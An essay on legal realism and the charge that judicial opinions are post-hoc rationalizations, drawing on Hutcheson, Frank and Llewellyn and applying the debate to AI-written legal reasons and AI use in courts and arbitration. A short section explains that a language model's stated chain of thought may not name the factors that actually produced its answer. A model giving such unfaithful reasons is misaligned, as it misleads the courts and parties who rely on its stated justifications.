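# Legal realism and the charge that human judicial opinions are also post-hoc rationalizations

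## What judicial opinions are and what it means to call them rationalizations

A judicial opinion is the written text in which a court states its reasons for a decision. In the United States and other common-law countries, these texts contain much of the law, because later courts take from them the rules they have to apply. Since the 1920s, some American lawyers and judges have argued that opinions do not show how judges decide, because judges reach a result on other grounds and then look for law to support it. Reasons composed this way are usually called post-hoc rationalizations, meaning that they were written after the decision to support it and are not necessarily what caused it. Now that computer programs can write opinions too, defenders of machine-written reasons cite this charge against people who distrust such reasons.

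### What an opinion contains, and who writes and reads it

The Eleventh Circuit's *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) illustrates the parts of a judicial opinion. It opens with a caption that names the parties, the court the case came from and the three judges who heard it. The court then sets out the facts. James Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard and was then sued for allegedly doing so negligently. His insurer refused to defend him, so he sued the insurer. The court next states the law, here an Alabama rule that makes an insurance application part of the policy. In its reasoning, the court applies that rule to the facts and concludes that the policy did not cover this job because Snell had written in his application that his work included no recreational or playground equipment. The opinion ends with the order, which settles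 who won.

The law firm Bradley Arant Boult Cummings recounts in *Using ChatGPT to Interpret Insurance Policies?* that a district court gave the insurer judgment against Snell without a trial, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed, meaning that it let the judgment stand. In an appeal like this one, the losing side asks a higher court to review the decision. The higher court considers questions of law afresh but mostly leaves findings of fact alone.

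An opinion also matters to people who had no part in the dispute, because it can set a precedent that later courts must follow or take into account. Re (2024) points out in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that a court's holding, the rule that later courts draw from a case, gets much or all of its content from the justification around it. If the Eleventh Circuit had reasoned that trampolines are not landscaping, Snell would still have lost, but a later landscaper who had made no such statement in an application would face a very different precedent.

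The readers of a judicial opinion include the parties, lawyers advising other clients, trial judges and the judges who hear appeals. Lately they also include software. Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026) reported on a judge who addressed AI programs directly.

According to Re, law clerks, usually recent graduates who work for a judge for a year or two, "ghostwrite" the vast majority of American judicial opinions. Re compares a judge's chambers to a painter's studio, where apprentices do much of the work and the master signs it. Re calls the results "ratified rationalizations", texts that somebody else writes and the judge then endorses. A clerk who already knows how the case will come out is writing reasons for another person's decision.

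Formalism is the habit of deciding cases by applying legal rules without regard to sympathy or policy, or the view that judges decide cases this way. If they do, the argument in an opinion is also a fair account of how the judge reached the result. The legal realists, an American movement of the 1920s to 1940s, held instead that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and that rules often do not determine the result. They thought judges tend to reach the result first, through what the Texas federal judge Joseph Hutcheson called a hunch, and find the legal reasons later.

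### Four charges in one word

Calling an opinion a "rationalization" conflates at least four complaints. The order charge is that the decision came before the reasons. The cause charge is that the stated reasons did not cause the decision. The sincerity charge is that the writer does not believe those reasons. The quality charge is that the reasons are bad, because they misstate the law or because the result does not follow from them.

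Even in a small case, the reason a judge gives for a decision can differ from what led her to it. Suppose a tenant moves out and wants a $1,200 deposit back, but the landlord keeps it, citing scratches on the floor. A statute gives landlords thirty days to send an itemized list of damage, and a landlord who misses the deadline must return the whole deposit. This landlord sent the list on day forty-one. The judge orders him to pay, and her opinion gives the missed deadline as the reason. She could have written the same opinion, word for word, whether the deadline led her to that decision or she reached it some other way.

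Suppose the judge has handled hundreds of deposit cases. She sees the two dates in the file, knows at once that the tenant wins, and puts the argument into words only when she sits down to write a week later. Here the order charge is true and the rest are false: the late date moved her, she believes it matters, and the law agrees. (Strictly, nothing that comes after a decision can have caused it. The order charge therefore has to be about when the judge formulated her reasons, not about when the fact behind them first registered with her. Somebody who shows that the formulation came late has not yet shown that the fact did no work.)

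Another judge with the same file goes through the statute line by line and writes out the whole argument before she decides. She then rules against the landlord because he sneered at the tenant in court. She would have excused the delay if he had been polite, and she would have found fault with the list's itemization if he had sent it on time. She doesn't notice this and sincerely thinks the deadline decided the case. Her argument is sound and she had it before she decided, but it made no difference to her decision, so only the cause charge is true.

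A case where only the sincerity charge holds is harder to construct, because people are not often moved by reasons they disbelieve, but precedent makes it possible. Suppose the judge privately thinks that the thirty days start when the landlord gets the keys back, which would make this list timely. A higher court has ruled that they start on moving day. She looks up that ruling, follows it, and writes in her own voice that its reading is plainly correct. Suppose also that the higher court is right. She doesn't believe the reading she states, but it is good law, and it came before her decision and produced it, since she would have decided the other way under a contrary ruling.

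Only the quality charge applies if the statute counts working days and the judge overlooks this. Forty-one calendar days contain at most thirty working days, so the list was on time. The judge reasons carefully from the wrong count, believes every step and rules accordingly, and her opinion accurately reports that mistaken reasoning.

Each charge needs its own kind of evidence. A reader with the opinion and the statute book can test the quality charge without knowing anything about the judge's mind. Notes and drafts might bear on the order charge, and private letters or later admissions might bear on the sincerity charge. The cause charge is harder to test, because the opinion doesn't help and the judge's own memory may not either. The test is to change one factor, such as the landlord's manners, keep the rest of the case the same, and see whether the result changes. Philosophers make a related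 distinction between discovery, which is how a person reached a conclusion, and justification, which is whether good reasons support it. The order and cause charges are about discovery, so both could be true of a judge whose opinion completely justifies the result.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which are adjusted in training, first to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing and then to favor answers that human raters or automatic checks score highly. If a user asks for a ruling followed by reasons, the model produces the ruling first, so the reasons are literally post-hoc.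 Many current models instead produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. Each new word depends on the text so far, so the chain can influence the answer, but it doesn't always do so. Most of the calculation never appears as text, and the answer may be almost certain before the chain begins. Researchers call the degree to which stated reasons name the factors that changed the decision "faithfulness", so unfaithfulness is the machine version of the cause charge.

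The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by Eric Posner, a law professor who has run experiments on AI judges. Posner said it is not clear that the reasons a model gives are the motivations for its decisions. He also observed that models learn law from the "official story", the formal reasoning in published opinions, without access to the motives and institutional pressures behind it. If the realists were right that this reasoning is rationalization, then models have learned to give reasons from rationalizations.

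### AI in courts and arbitration

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on American judges' use of AI. The survey went to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. AI was used by 1.8% to draft documents filed in cases, by 4.5% to inform decisions and by 1.8% to make them. Since 110 judges answered that question, 1.8% is two people.

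The drafting figure probably understates how much AI-generated text reaches opinions, because it covers only what judges do themselves, and clerks do most of the drafting. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and several said they did not know what their staff did. Jaitley and colleagues think under-reporting is more likely than over-reporting. The numbers are also a year old. In October 2025, two federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, acknowledged that staff had used AI to draft orders that misidentified people and misquoted state law (Murph 2026, *Guardrails First*). Both said the drafts had skipped the usual review in chambers.

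Judges who use AI openly mostly use it for more modest tasks. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, has a tool build a timeline of each case before a hearing. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) quotes him as saying this would take a clerk up to an hour. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that other judges are trying the tools on jury instructions, procedural histories and questions for hearings. The federal courts have no common standard for these uses. In November, the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) reported that a New York state senator had proposed barring judges from using fabricated legal authority in their writings.

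Some judges have described in detail how they used AI. Colin Birss, of the Court of Appeal in England, said in 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the paragraph into a judgment. Re quotes him as explaining that he knew it was right because he had been about to write the same thing. The fullest account is Judge Kevin Newsom's concurrence (a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result) in *Snell*, which Losey (2024) reprinted in *Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case*. Newsom had spent hours on whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", a word the policy left undefined. The dictionaries did not settle it. After looking at photographs of the site, he felt that it did not count, but he couldn't say why, and he distrusted gut decisions. So a clerk asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the word. The reply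 included paths, fences and water features, much like Newsom's own understanding of the word. Asked directly about in-ground trampolines, ChatGPT answered that installing one can be landscaping. Google's Bard gave a similar answer.

None of it affected the outcome, because Snell's application settled the case. Newsom's answer to whether such models can help courts find ordinary meaning was a "pretty firm 'maybe.'" Daniel Ho of Stanford is less hopeful, and objects in The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) that the method treats a chatbot as a lookup engine for American English and ignores how companies train and tune it. The concurrence matters to the charge of rationalization mainly because it shows what an opinion can leave out. The court's opinion rests on the application and doesn't mention Newsom's photographs or queries, so someone who read only that opinion wouldn't know he had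 spent time on them. The omission is no sign of bad faith, since the application was enough to decide the case.

Arbitration, in which the parties agree to let a private decision-maker rather than a court resolve their dispute, has gone further. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association announced that it had opened an AI system to two-party construction cases decided on documents alone. The association's page *AI Arbitrator* describes the process. Both sides must opt in. The system summarizes their claims and evidence, and they check the summaries. It then analyzes the key issues, with feedback from a human arbitrator, and drafts a proposed award, which the arbitrator reviews, revises as needed and issues. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft. The association advertises faster and cheaper resolution,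 but the system had not produced an award as of March, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

The association stresses that a human always decides, but the program writes the first draft of the reasons, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much the arbitrator added. A Canadian court has already set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI, and Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors.

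### The parity argument

Critics of AI judges say that a machine writes its reasons to fit a result, and that those reasons do not show what produced the result. According to the parity argument, human opinions are rationalizations too, yet courts and the public accept them, so nobody should reject machine-written reasons on this ground. Does this argument succeed against each of the four charges, and does it still hold given that a human opinion binds later courts and exposes the judge who signed it to criticism?

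## The hunch theory of judging

The best-known statement of the charge that judges decide first and find reasons afterward came from a judge describing his own work. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) looked back on eighteen years as a lawyer and eleven as a trial judge. He had at first thought of law as a set of compartments, and believed that judges decided a case by rearranging its facts until they fit the right one. Then, at the end of a hard trial, he heard a learned judge announce that he would brood over the case and wait for his hunch. Hutcheson took this for a poor joke, but by 1929 he thought good judges ought to decide difficult cases this way.

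### From the file to the hunch

Hutcheson borrowed the outline of his method from Rabelais, the French satirist, whose Judge Bridlegoose reads everything both sides have filed and then rolls dice, large ones for plain cases and small ones for hard cases. Hutcheson prepares in the same way, rereading the evidence and arguments of both parties and trying to resolve the seeming conflicts in the law they cite. Instead of rolling dice, he then decides a plain case more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. If the case turns on a fine point of law or fact, he thinks it over, lets his imagination play and waits for an "intuitive flash of understanding". He goes through the legal categories and concepts only after that flash, looking for one that will support the result.

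Hutcheson's example is a patent case. A valid patent required an invention, and the two sides disagreed about whether the device was one or only the kind of improvement a skilled mechanic would make. Hutcheson told the lawyers from the bench that he would read everything and then let his mind "hunch it out". If the device contained a flash of invention, he said, his mind would answer with a flash, and if it didn't, he would see only a mechanical advance. One lawyer, who worked by hunches himself, thanked him for being open about his method, while the other looked impatient. The hunch came, and Hutcheson ruled that the device was an invention and that the other side had infringed the patent. He then "bewordled" his opinion, as he put it, so well that both sides accepted the result. The first lawyer accepted it because he thought the hunch was correct, and the second because he liked the argument.

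The story is weaker evidence than it looks for the view that judges decide on nonlegal grounds. Whether the device was an invention was the legal question, and the hunch answered that question. Hutcheson doesn't report that he liked the inventor or wanted small firms to beat large ones. By his own account the order charge is true of this opinion, but its central reason, that the device was inventive, is also what he says moved him. (That both sides accepted the ruling shows only that the opinion was persuasive. A wrong ruling with a clever opinion might have ended the same way.)

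A treatise writer named Roberts had complained that judges in patent cases were guessing, and that a guess gives no rule for the next case. Roberts wanted purely objective criteria. Hutcheson answered that judges who have heard one expert call a device a flight of genius and another call it drudgery know better than to rely on them. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because inventors and their competitors still need some idea of what the next judge will do.

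For collisions at sea, where each crew swears that the other ship was at fault, he used a different method. He repeatedly replayed the collision in his head, with every witness in the place his own testimony gave him, until he had a hunch about what had really happened. Then he rearranged the scene to match the hunch and replayed it to see whether it worked. The hunch had to fit the testimony before he relied on it, which is more of a test than anything he describes in the patent case.

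### What the short version leaves out

Hutcheson says he is writing about the judgment itself, as opposed to "the rationalization by the judge on that pronouncement". People who quote the phrase as a confession tend to leave out the reading and brooding that come before the hunch. They also leave out his comparison with lawyers, who have clients and therefore follow only the hunches that lead toward winning. A judge has no client, only "a roving commission to find the just solution", and follows a hunch wherever it goes. But once the judge has a solution in view, Hutcheson says, he stops being impartial and becomes an earnest advocate for it, and he looks for law as an advocate would.

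Existing legal categories do constrain the judge somewhat. A judge must at least appear reasonable, and Hutcheson says the judge will feel uncomfortable unless he can find a category that at least seems to support his view. Sometimes he must almost invent one, but never entirely, because a new category has to fit among the old ones. Judge Newsom's distrust of his own gut feeling about the trampoline is a recent example of this discomfort.

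In Hutcheson's 1929 article, a judge's discomfort at lacking acceptable reasons is not much of a check on the hunch. Hutcheson holds that a judge should decide a hard case only when he has the feeling of the decision, whether or not he can then produce acceptable reasons. He speaks warmly of colleagues whose judgments were sound although higher courts hardly ever affirmed them for the reasons they gave. Jerome Frank, the lawyer who did most to spread the hunch theory, made the check stricter. In a passage quoted in *"Discovery" in Judicial Decision-Making* (Anderson, 1992), Frank says that a person who can't find acceptable premises for a conclusion will drop it and seek another, unless he is "arbitrary or mad". Hutcheson later moved some way in this direction. *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition* (Ralli, 2025) reports that he wrote in 1961 that his title had misled people,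 and that he had never meant to let judges disregard applicable precedent because they thought abstract justice favored the other side.

Hutcheson says in the article that after the judge has decided, the way to the hunch "becomes wholly lost to view". If so, he could report that a hunch came and roughly when, but not what in the file had produced it. He would not have known, for example, if the inventor's manner on the witness stand had swayed his decision in the patent case. His testimony is therefore decent evidence for the order charge, though from only one judge, and almost no evidence for or against the cause charge.

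### Working backward from a conclusion

Hutcheson drew on a 1925 article by the law professor Max Radin. In Radin's account, as Hutcheson retells it, a judge hears the case, decides how it ought to come out, and then searches for a legal category it will fit into. The hard part is stating the reasons so that they will be accepted. A result seems desirable to a judge if his training, experience and general point of view make it look like the legal consequence that ought to follow from the facts. Hutcheson accepted this account and thought judges were right to work this way. But Radin's judge starts by asking who ought to win, while Hutcheson in the patent case started by asking whether there was an invention. Starting with who ought to win lets a judge's sympathies influence the decision much more.

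The philosopher John Dewey had already argued that everybody thinks backward to some extent. *Logical Method and Law* (Dewey, 1924) criticizes the syllogism, in which a general rule and a particular fact together yield a conclusion, as in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." Dewey observes that the jurors at Socrates's trial didn't need to establish that he was mortal. They had to decide whether he should die at a particular time and in a particular way, and no general principle could tell them. In Dewey's account, people start from a confused situation and a vague anticipation of how it might come out, then look for principles and facts that will support that conclusion or help them choose between rival ones. A lawyer does this for a client, and as he learns more law he sees the facts differently, which sends him back to different law. Dewey does not treat the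 lawyer as a model, however, because the lawyer has committed himself to one side in advance.

Dewey's thinker and Hutcheson's judge both work backward, but Dewey's thinker can still change his mind while he looks for premises, so the reasons he ends up with helped to produce the conclusion. Hutcheson's judge has mostly settled the result before he starts looking, so only he is rationalizing in the sense that worries critics of judges.

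Dewey separated the logic of search from the logic of exposition. While a judge is searching, he sees two sides to the case and may be surprised by the outcome. By the time he writes the opinion, he has a definite solution, and he gives grounds for it so that the decision won't look arbitrary and people can see how courts will treat similar cases. Dewey thought this need to justify decisions to others probably led people to develop formal logic. But he also thought that a judge who can't keep the personal element out of a decision, yet must make it look impersonal, may be tempted to replace the thinking that led him to it with language that only sounds rigorous.

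Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, was more cautious. In *The Nature of the Judicial Process*, Cardozo (1921) described judicial decisions as a "strange compound" of ingredients that include custom, social welfare and the judge's own standards of justice, in varying proportions. He admired the hunch article when it appeared but, as Ralli recounts, regarded the hunch as only one stage of judging. When another American judge said that he listened to everything and waited until he "felt" one way or the other, Cardozo remarked that the judge had left out the preparation and the brooding.

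### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom gave the standard reply to this in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). In his argument, which Anderson sets out in detail, a scientist announces a cancer vaccine and says he found it by writing a thousand chemical combinations on slips of paper and drawing one from a hat. This is a ridiculous way to find a vaccine, but it has no bearing on whether the vaccine works, which others can test. Wasserstrom says the same of judges. The hunch belongs to the process of discovery and the opinion to the process of justification. Because an opinion does not report how the judge reached the result, showing that he reached it some other way does not refute the opinion.

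Wasserstrom did not think a hunch could justify a decision by itself. The judge has to show that the decision follows from a legal rule and that the rule is worth having. Courts mostly agree, but in a 1964 obscenity case, Justice Potter Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote "I know it when I see it". *The Role of Intuition in Judicial Decisionmaking* (Wright, 2006) argues that this disturbs readers because Stewart offered nothing besides his intuition. He could surely have pointed to features of the film that supported his conclusion, and a disappointed litigant was entitled to see that he had considered them.

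Some legal theorists think Wasserstrom separated discovery from justification too sharply. Zenon Bankowski objected that nobody calls an untested drug a discovery, so testing is part of discovery. Anderson adds that Wasserstrom made Frank's view sound cruder than it was, because Frank held that judges check their tentative conclusions against legal rules before settling on them. If judges do test their hunches this way, legal reasons enter the process before the decision is final, so the charge that the reasons come after the decision is only partly true.

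Hutcheson compared judges to mathematicians. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had described how he made his own discoveries, and Ralli identifies his account as an ancestor of the judicial hunch. Poincaré would work on a problem until he got stuck, then rest or travel, and the idea would arrive unexpectedly, perhaps while he was crossing a street. He then had to verify it, because wrong ideas can come with the same feeling of certainty as right ones. The published proof leaves out the false starts and may present the steps in an order in which nobody thought of them. Yet mathematicians don't dismiss a proof as a rationalization, because any competent reader can check the steps, and if they hold, the theorem is true however its author found it.

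Some judicial opinions can be checked in much the same way as a mathematical proof. In the case of the tenant's deposit, anyone with the statute and a calendar can confirm that the landlord was late. But Hutcheson was writing about hard cases, where the comparison fails. A valid proof of a theorem rules out a valid proof of its negation, unless mathematics is inconsistent, whereas both parties to a lawsuit often have respectable legal arguments. Neil MacCormick, who defended Wasserstrom's distinction, granted that rival rulings can each follow validly from a rule and the proven facts. He therefore added a second round of tests, in which the judge asks which ruling has better consequences and which fits better with the rest of the law. These tests require judgment, and the judge who applies them already has a hunch about the answer.

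A further difficulty is that mathematicians argue from axioms and earlier theorems that their readers share, while a trial judge has to choose some of the premises. The judge decides which witnesses to believe and often which of two readings of a rule to adopt. Dewey pointed out that once acceptable premises are settled, so is the conclusion. Choosing the premises may therefore be most of the decision, and appellate courts largely do not review the findings of fact among them.

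If a competent judge could write a sound opinion for either side in the patent case, Judge Bridlegoose could roll his small dice, get the patent owner, and write a sound opinion for that side. A vaccine that a scientist draws from a hat protects people as well as any other, but the company that loses to the dice has a real grievance, because another roll would have produced an equally good opinion in its favor. Wasserstrom's distinction answers the cause charge where the law permits only one result, but where the law permits two, even a good opinion doesn't explain why the judge chose one over the other.

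### When a trained hunch is reliable

Psychologists have since given a less mysterious account of hunches. On the view Herbert Simon made influential, a cue in the situation calls up information from the expert's memory, and that information contains the answer. Gary Klein found that experienced firefighters under time pressure don't compare options. They recognize the kind of fire and take the first course of action that looks workable. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, applies the same idea to judges. A baseball umpire calls a strike with hardly any conscious thought, but he has internalized the rule defining a strike. A judge's quick reaction may likewise come from deep knowledge of the law. If so, her opinion can state the true cause of her decision, as the experienced judge's did in the deposit case.

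Schauer thinks that Hutcheson, and Frank much more so, meant something stronger, that hunches come less from law than from factors the law doesn't officially recognize. This reading fits Frank well but fits Hutcheson's 1929 article less well. Hutcheson does say that the impulse behind a decision is a sense of what is right or wrong in that case, but he never lists politics or dislike of a litigant among its sources.

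Whether a hunch deserves trust seems to depend on what it is about. Berger (2013), in *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch*, argues that intuition misleads judges when they assess people or predict the future, as when they decide that a witness looks trustworthy or that one parent will do better than the other. A few familiar details suggest a pattern, and the judge stops looking further. Berger thinks the same process helps judges solve legal problems, because a cue can bring to mind a parallel case or an unexpected line of argument that they can then examine. Feedback probably explains some of the difference, since a judge who misreads a precedent may hear about it from a higher court, while one who believes a liar will seldom find out. Hutcheson had noticed the problem with witnesses, and after eleven years he was convinced that the smartest liars often made the most satisfactory ones.

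Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007), in *Blinking on the Bench*, similarly conclude from studies of judicial decision making that snap judgments are surprisingly accurate but can also lead to error. Writing out the reasons for a hunch may help judges catch such errors, and many judges describe drafts that "won't write". However, Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, reviews psychological research in which people made some kinds of decisions less well when they tried to justify them in words. The judgments most at risk are those that depend on more facts and context than anyone can fully articulate. Most of this research was done outside the courts, so it gives judges reason to be cautious about written reasons but little reason to drop them.

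Ralli objects that recognition is the wrong model for the cases Hutcheson cared about. Hutcheson decided familiar cases by rule of thumb and relied on hunches only when nothing familiar settled the matter. Ralli proposes that a good intuition in such a case is a locator, "often wrong, but in the right place", which helps the judge see where to keep working but doesn't supply the answer. The description is attractive, but it rests on Aristotle, Poincaré and what judges have said about themselves, and nobody has measured how often judges' hunches point to the right place.

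In a 2005 interview that Ralli quotes, Justice Anthony Kennedy asked more of the judge than Hutcheson did. Kennedy saw nothing wrong with starting with a quick judgment, but he said the judge must then put the reason into words and ask whether it is logical, fair and in accord with the law. If it fails any of these tests, he said, "you have to go back and do it all over again."

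## Rule skepticism and fact skepticism

Justice Kennedy asked judges to drop a quick judgment when they can't reconcile their reason for it with the law. That check works only if the law rules out some results and the judge has the facts right. Some legal realists doubted that the law rules out many results in the cases that reach appeal courts. Others, led by Jerome Frank, thought the facts were a greater source of uncertainty.

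### Frank's division of the realists

Frank came to regret the name "realist". In a late preface to *Law and the Modern Mind* (Frank, 1949), first published in 1930, he wrote that the so-called realists shared only a skepticism about some conventional legal theories and a wish to reform the courts. He complained that critics who treated them as a school reasoned like someone who hears that Jones disagrees with Smith about the tariff and Robinson disagrees with Smith about sauerkraut juice, and concludes that Jones and Robinson agree about everything.

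Jerome Frank sorted the legal realists into two groups. Rule skeptics doubt that the rules in judicial opinions, which they call "paper rules", let a lawyer predict what courts will do. They hope to find "real rules" behind them, meaning regularities in how courts actually decide. Frank's main example of a rule skeptic was Karl Llewellyn, a law professor at Columbia. Fact skeptics share the doubt about paper rules, but they think real rules wouldn't help much either, because in most lawsuits nobody can predict what facts the trial court will find. Frank counted himself a fact skeptic, and he complained that the rule skeptics studied appellate opinions almost exclusively.

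Frank (1931), in *Are Judges Human?*, gives the example of a building owner who shows his lawyer a lease that ends on January 2, 1932, and asks whether he can evict the tenant that day. The rules about leases are about as clear as legal rules get. But the tenant may claim that the owner agreed to renew, or that they both meant the lease to run another year, and he may bring witnesses who are lying or mistaken. If the judge believes them, the tenant stays. Frank concluded that a lawsuit over a lease is as much of a gamble as one over a car accident.

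Frank was arguing with John Dickinson, a critic of the realists, who had offered the example of a will with one witness's signature in a state that requires two. Dickinson said that the rule settles such a case without any discretion. Frank answered that the rule really begins with "If the judge thinks", since someone can always dispute whether a witness signed. His reply is good for a will with two signatures, one of them doubtful, but poor for Dickinson's example, because it's hard to see what testimony could establish a second signature when the will has only one.

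Frank summarized the conventional theory as R × F = D, meaning that rules times facts equals decision. His own version was S × P = D, where S is the stimuli that affect the judge and P is the judge's personality. The multiplication is not literal, and Frank called the schemes crude. He wrote that personality was central and that legal rules were among the things that deflect it. His formula has very little content as a theory. A formalist could accept it, because a rule is one of the stimuli and respect for rules is a personality trait.

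Frank (1948), in *Say It with Music*, proposed a better formula, R × SF = D, where R is the legal rule, SF is the facts as the judge subjectively sees them, and D is the decision. This formula restores the rule, and personality now enters mainly through the findings of fact. Witnesses may misperceive, misremember or misreport an event. The judge then has to decide whom to believe, and may react to a witness's red hair, deep voice or nervous tics without knowing it. Frank gave many examples of such reactions but did not measure them.

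Frank is also milder about rules in the late preface than his reputation suggests. He protested that a chemist who mentions the hydrogen in water isn't sneering at the oxygen. He thought that when nobody disputes the facts, able lawyers guess the result correctly in most cases. The facts are undisputed in most appeals, which were Llewellyn's subject.

### Two correct ways to read the same law

*Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision* (Llewellyn, 1950) starts from the fact that lawyers accept opposite methods of reading a precedent. On a narrow reading, an earlier case is authority only for what the court had to decide to reach its result, and any difference in the facts is a reason to set it aside. On a broad reading, it is authority for the rule the court relied on, and that rule applies to every later case where the reason behind it applies.

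A judge could read *Snell*, the trampoline case, either way without misreading it. Suppose a house painter writes in her insurance application that she never works above the third floor, and then drops a bucket from the fifth. Her insurer cites *Snell* and refuses to pay. One judge could say that *Snell* was about what kind of work a landscaper did and doesn't apply to how high a painter climbs. Another could say that *Snell* treats the answers in an application as part of the policy, so the painter loses.

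Llewellyn went through a single day's opinions from a state court he admired and counted 26 ways it handled its own precedents. He thought all 26 were correct. He called it silly to accuse courts of "twisting" precedents, because the accusation assumes that a precedent had one meaning to begin with.

Legal theorists now call this problem indeterminacy. In *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, Leiter (2010) calls the law rationally determinate if the legitimate legal reasons justify only one outcome, and indeterminate if they justify more than one. Llewellyn held that disputed points of law always have more than one correct answer available, and that the court has to choose.

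He said the same about statutes. Courts interpret them using canons, which are general maxims for reading legal language. Llewellyn printed 28 canons in a column headed "Thrust", and opposite each he set a "Parry" that courts also accept. Much of the list was the work of Charles Driscoll. One thrust is that a statute which expresses one thing excludes others. The parry is that it may mention some cases only as examples. Suppose the statute on tenants' deposits excuses a late list of damage when the tenant has left no forwarding address, and this landlord was late because he was unconscious in a hospital. If the court applies the thrust, the legislature allowed no other excuse, and the tenant gets back the whole $1,200. If it applies the parry, the missing address is only an example of a wider excuse for landlords who could not send a list, and this one may keep the cost of the scratched floor.

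Another pair deals with general words at the end of a list. Suppose a city bans "cars, trucks, motorcycles and other vehicles" from its park and fines a cyclist. The thrust is that the general words cover only things of the same kind as those listed. Everything on the list has an engine, so the cyclist doesn't owe the fine. The parry is that this canon is only an aid to finding the meaning and can't make a law narrower than its makers intended. If the council wanted to protect people on foot from anything fast on wheels, the cyclist has to pay.

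Many of the parries look more like exceptions to the thrusts than contradictions of them. For each of these two pairs, Llewellyn cites the same section of the same handbook in support of both halves, so the handbook's author presumably saw them as a rule and its limits. But someone still has to decide whether the exception applies, and in the park case that depends on what the council wanted, which the text of the ban doesn't reveal. The list therefore shows that the canons don't decide such cases by themselves. Something else may still decide them, and Llewellyn never denied that. He told lawyers to sell a reading by showing that it makes good sense of the situation.

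Llewellyn suggested that a court's choice among correct answers depends on its traditions, the temperament of its judges and, above all, their sense of the situation. Between 1880 and 1910, for example, American courts thought they should follow precedent strictly, yet they greatly expanded the precedents on injunctions against labor unions because they felt an urgent need for such injunctions.

Llewellyn estimated that in about six appeals out of ten, the court feels the sense of the situation so clearly that the authorities line up almost automatically. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure. If he is right, a judge in one of these cases will sincerely feel that the law left her no choice, even though her sense of the right result helped determine which distinctions she noticed. Her sincerity would therefore be weak evidence of what caused her decision.

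Llewellyn added that a court may use its leeway only to further what it sees as the sense of the situation, so a judge's motive helps determine whether a technique is correct. On this view, the opinion and the statute book are not always enough to test the quality charge. A narrow reading of *Snell* could be good law from one judge and an abuse from another who wrote the same words to help a friend.

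### Shared patterns or private quirks

The philosopher of law Brian Leiter has given the most influential modern account of what the realists had in common. In *Rethinking Legal Realism*, Leiter (1997) calls their shared view the Core Claim, which is that judges respond primarily to the stimulus of the facts. The realists meant that judges respond even to facts that no legal rule makes relevant, and that their sense of what would be fair on those facts usually matters more than the rules. Everybody agrees that judges respond to facts when a rule requires it, as when a judge checks the dates to apply a thirty-day deadline.

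According to Leiter, the realists disagreed about what shapes this sense of fairness. What he calls the "Sociological Wing", which includes Llewellyn and Herman Oliphant, thought judges share enough training and background to respond in similar ways, so their decisions form patterns. What he calls the "Idiosyncrasy Wing", which includes Frank and Hutcheson, stressed the individual judge's personality. Leiter thinks later writers have wrongly taken Frank's view for the whole movement's. He adds that even Frank did not think judges choose freely. Frank thought a judge's decisions have causes, but that these lie in a life history no outsider can trace.

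(Hutcheson's 1929 article fits this wing awkwardly, and Leiter's division doesn't match Frank's. Max Radin is a fact skeptic in Frank's list and belongs to the Sociological Wing in Leiter's.)

Oliphant's best-known example, from a 1928 article that Leiter quotes, concerns promises not to compete. Courts had upheld some of these promises and struck down others, and the decisions seemed to conflict. Oliphant sorted the cases by their facts and found that every promise the courts struck down was made by an employee who agreed not to compete with an employer after leaving the job, while those they upheld were made by people who had sold a business and agreed not to compete with the buyer.

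Oliphant thought both lines of decisions were sound. Guild regulations of the time, which the opinions did not mention, supported the rulings for employees, and economic conditions supported the rulings for buyers. Someone who buys the baker's business is paying partly for her customers, and would pay much less if she could take them back the next week. On this account, the judges had responded to a difference that their stated rules were too general to capture.

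However, at least one court had stated the difference openly. A section of a contracts treatise, *Promises Ancillary To Contracts Of Employment*, reports that in 1916 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a seller's promise and an employee's promise should be treated differently. This suggests that Oliphant had found a distinction judges care about. It also weakens the example as evidence that judges decide on nonlegal grounds, because a court that writes the distinction down has turned it into law. Oliphant would hardly have objected, since his article, *A Return to Stare Decisis*, was named after the Latin term for following precedent, and he wanted rules that stayed closer to the facts of the cases.

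Llewellyn gave an example where the opinions conceal more. New York courts held that a buyer who rejects a shipment and states his objections gives up any he left out. They sometimes applied this rule harshly, even to buyers who may not have known about the other defects. Llewellyn found that in each of the harsh cases the market price had fallen and the buyer was looking for a way out of the contract. If he read them correctly, the courts were using the rule to punish buyers for going back on a bargain. This is fairly good evidence for the cause charge, though nobody could rerun the cases with a rising market to see whether the buyers would have won.

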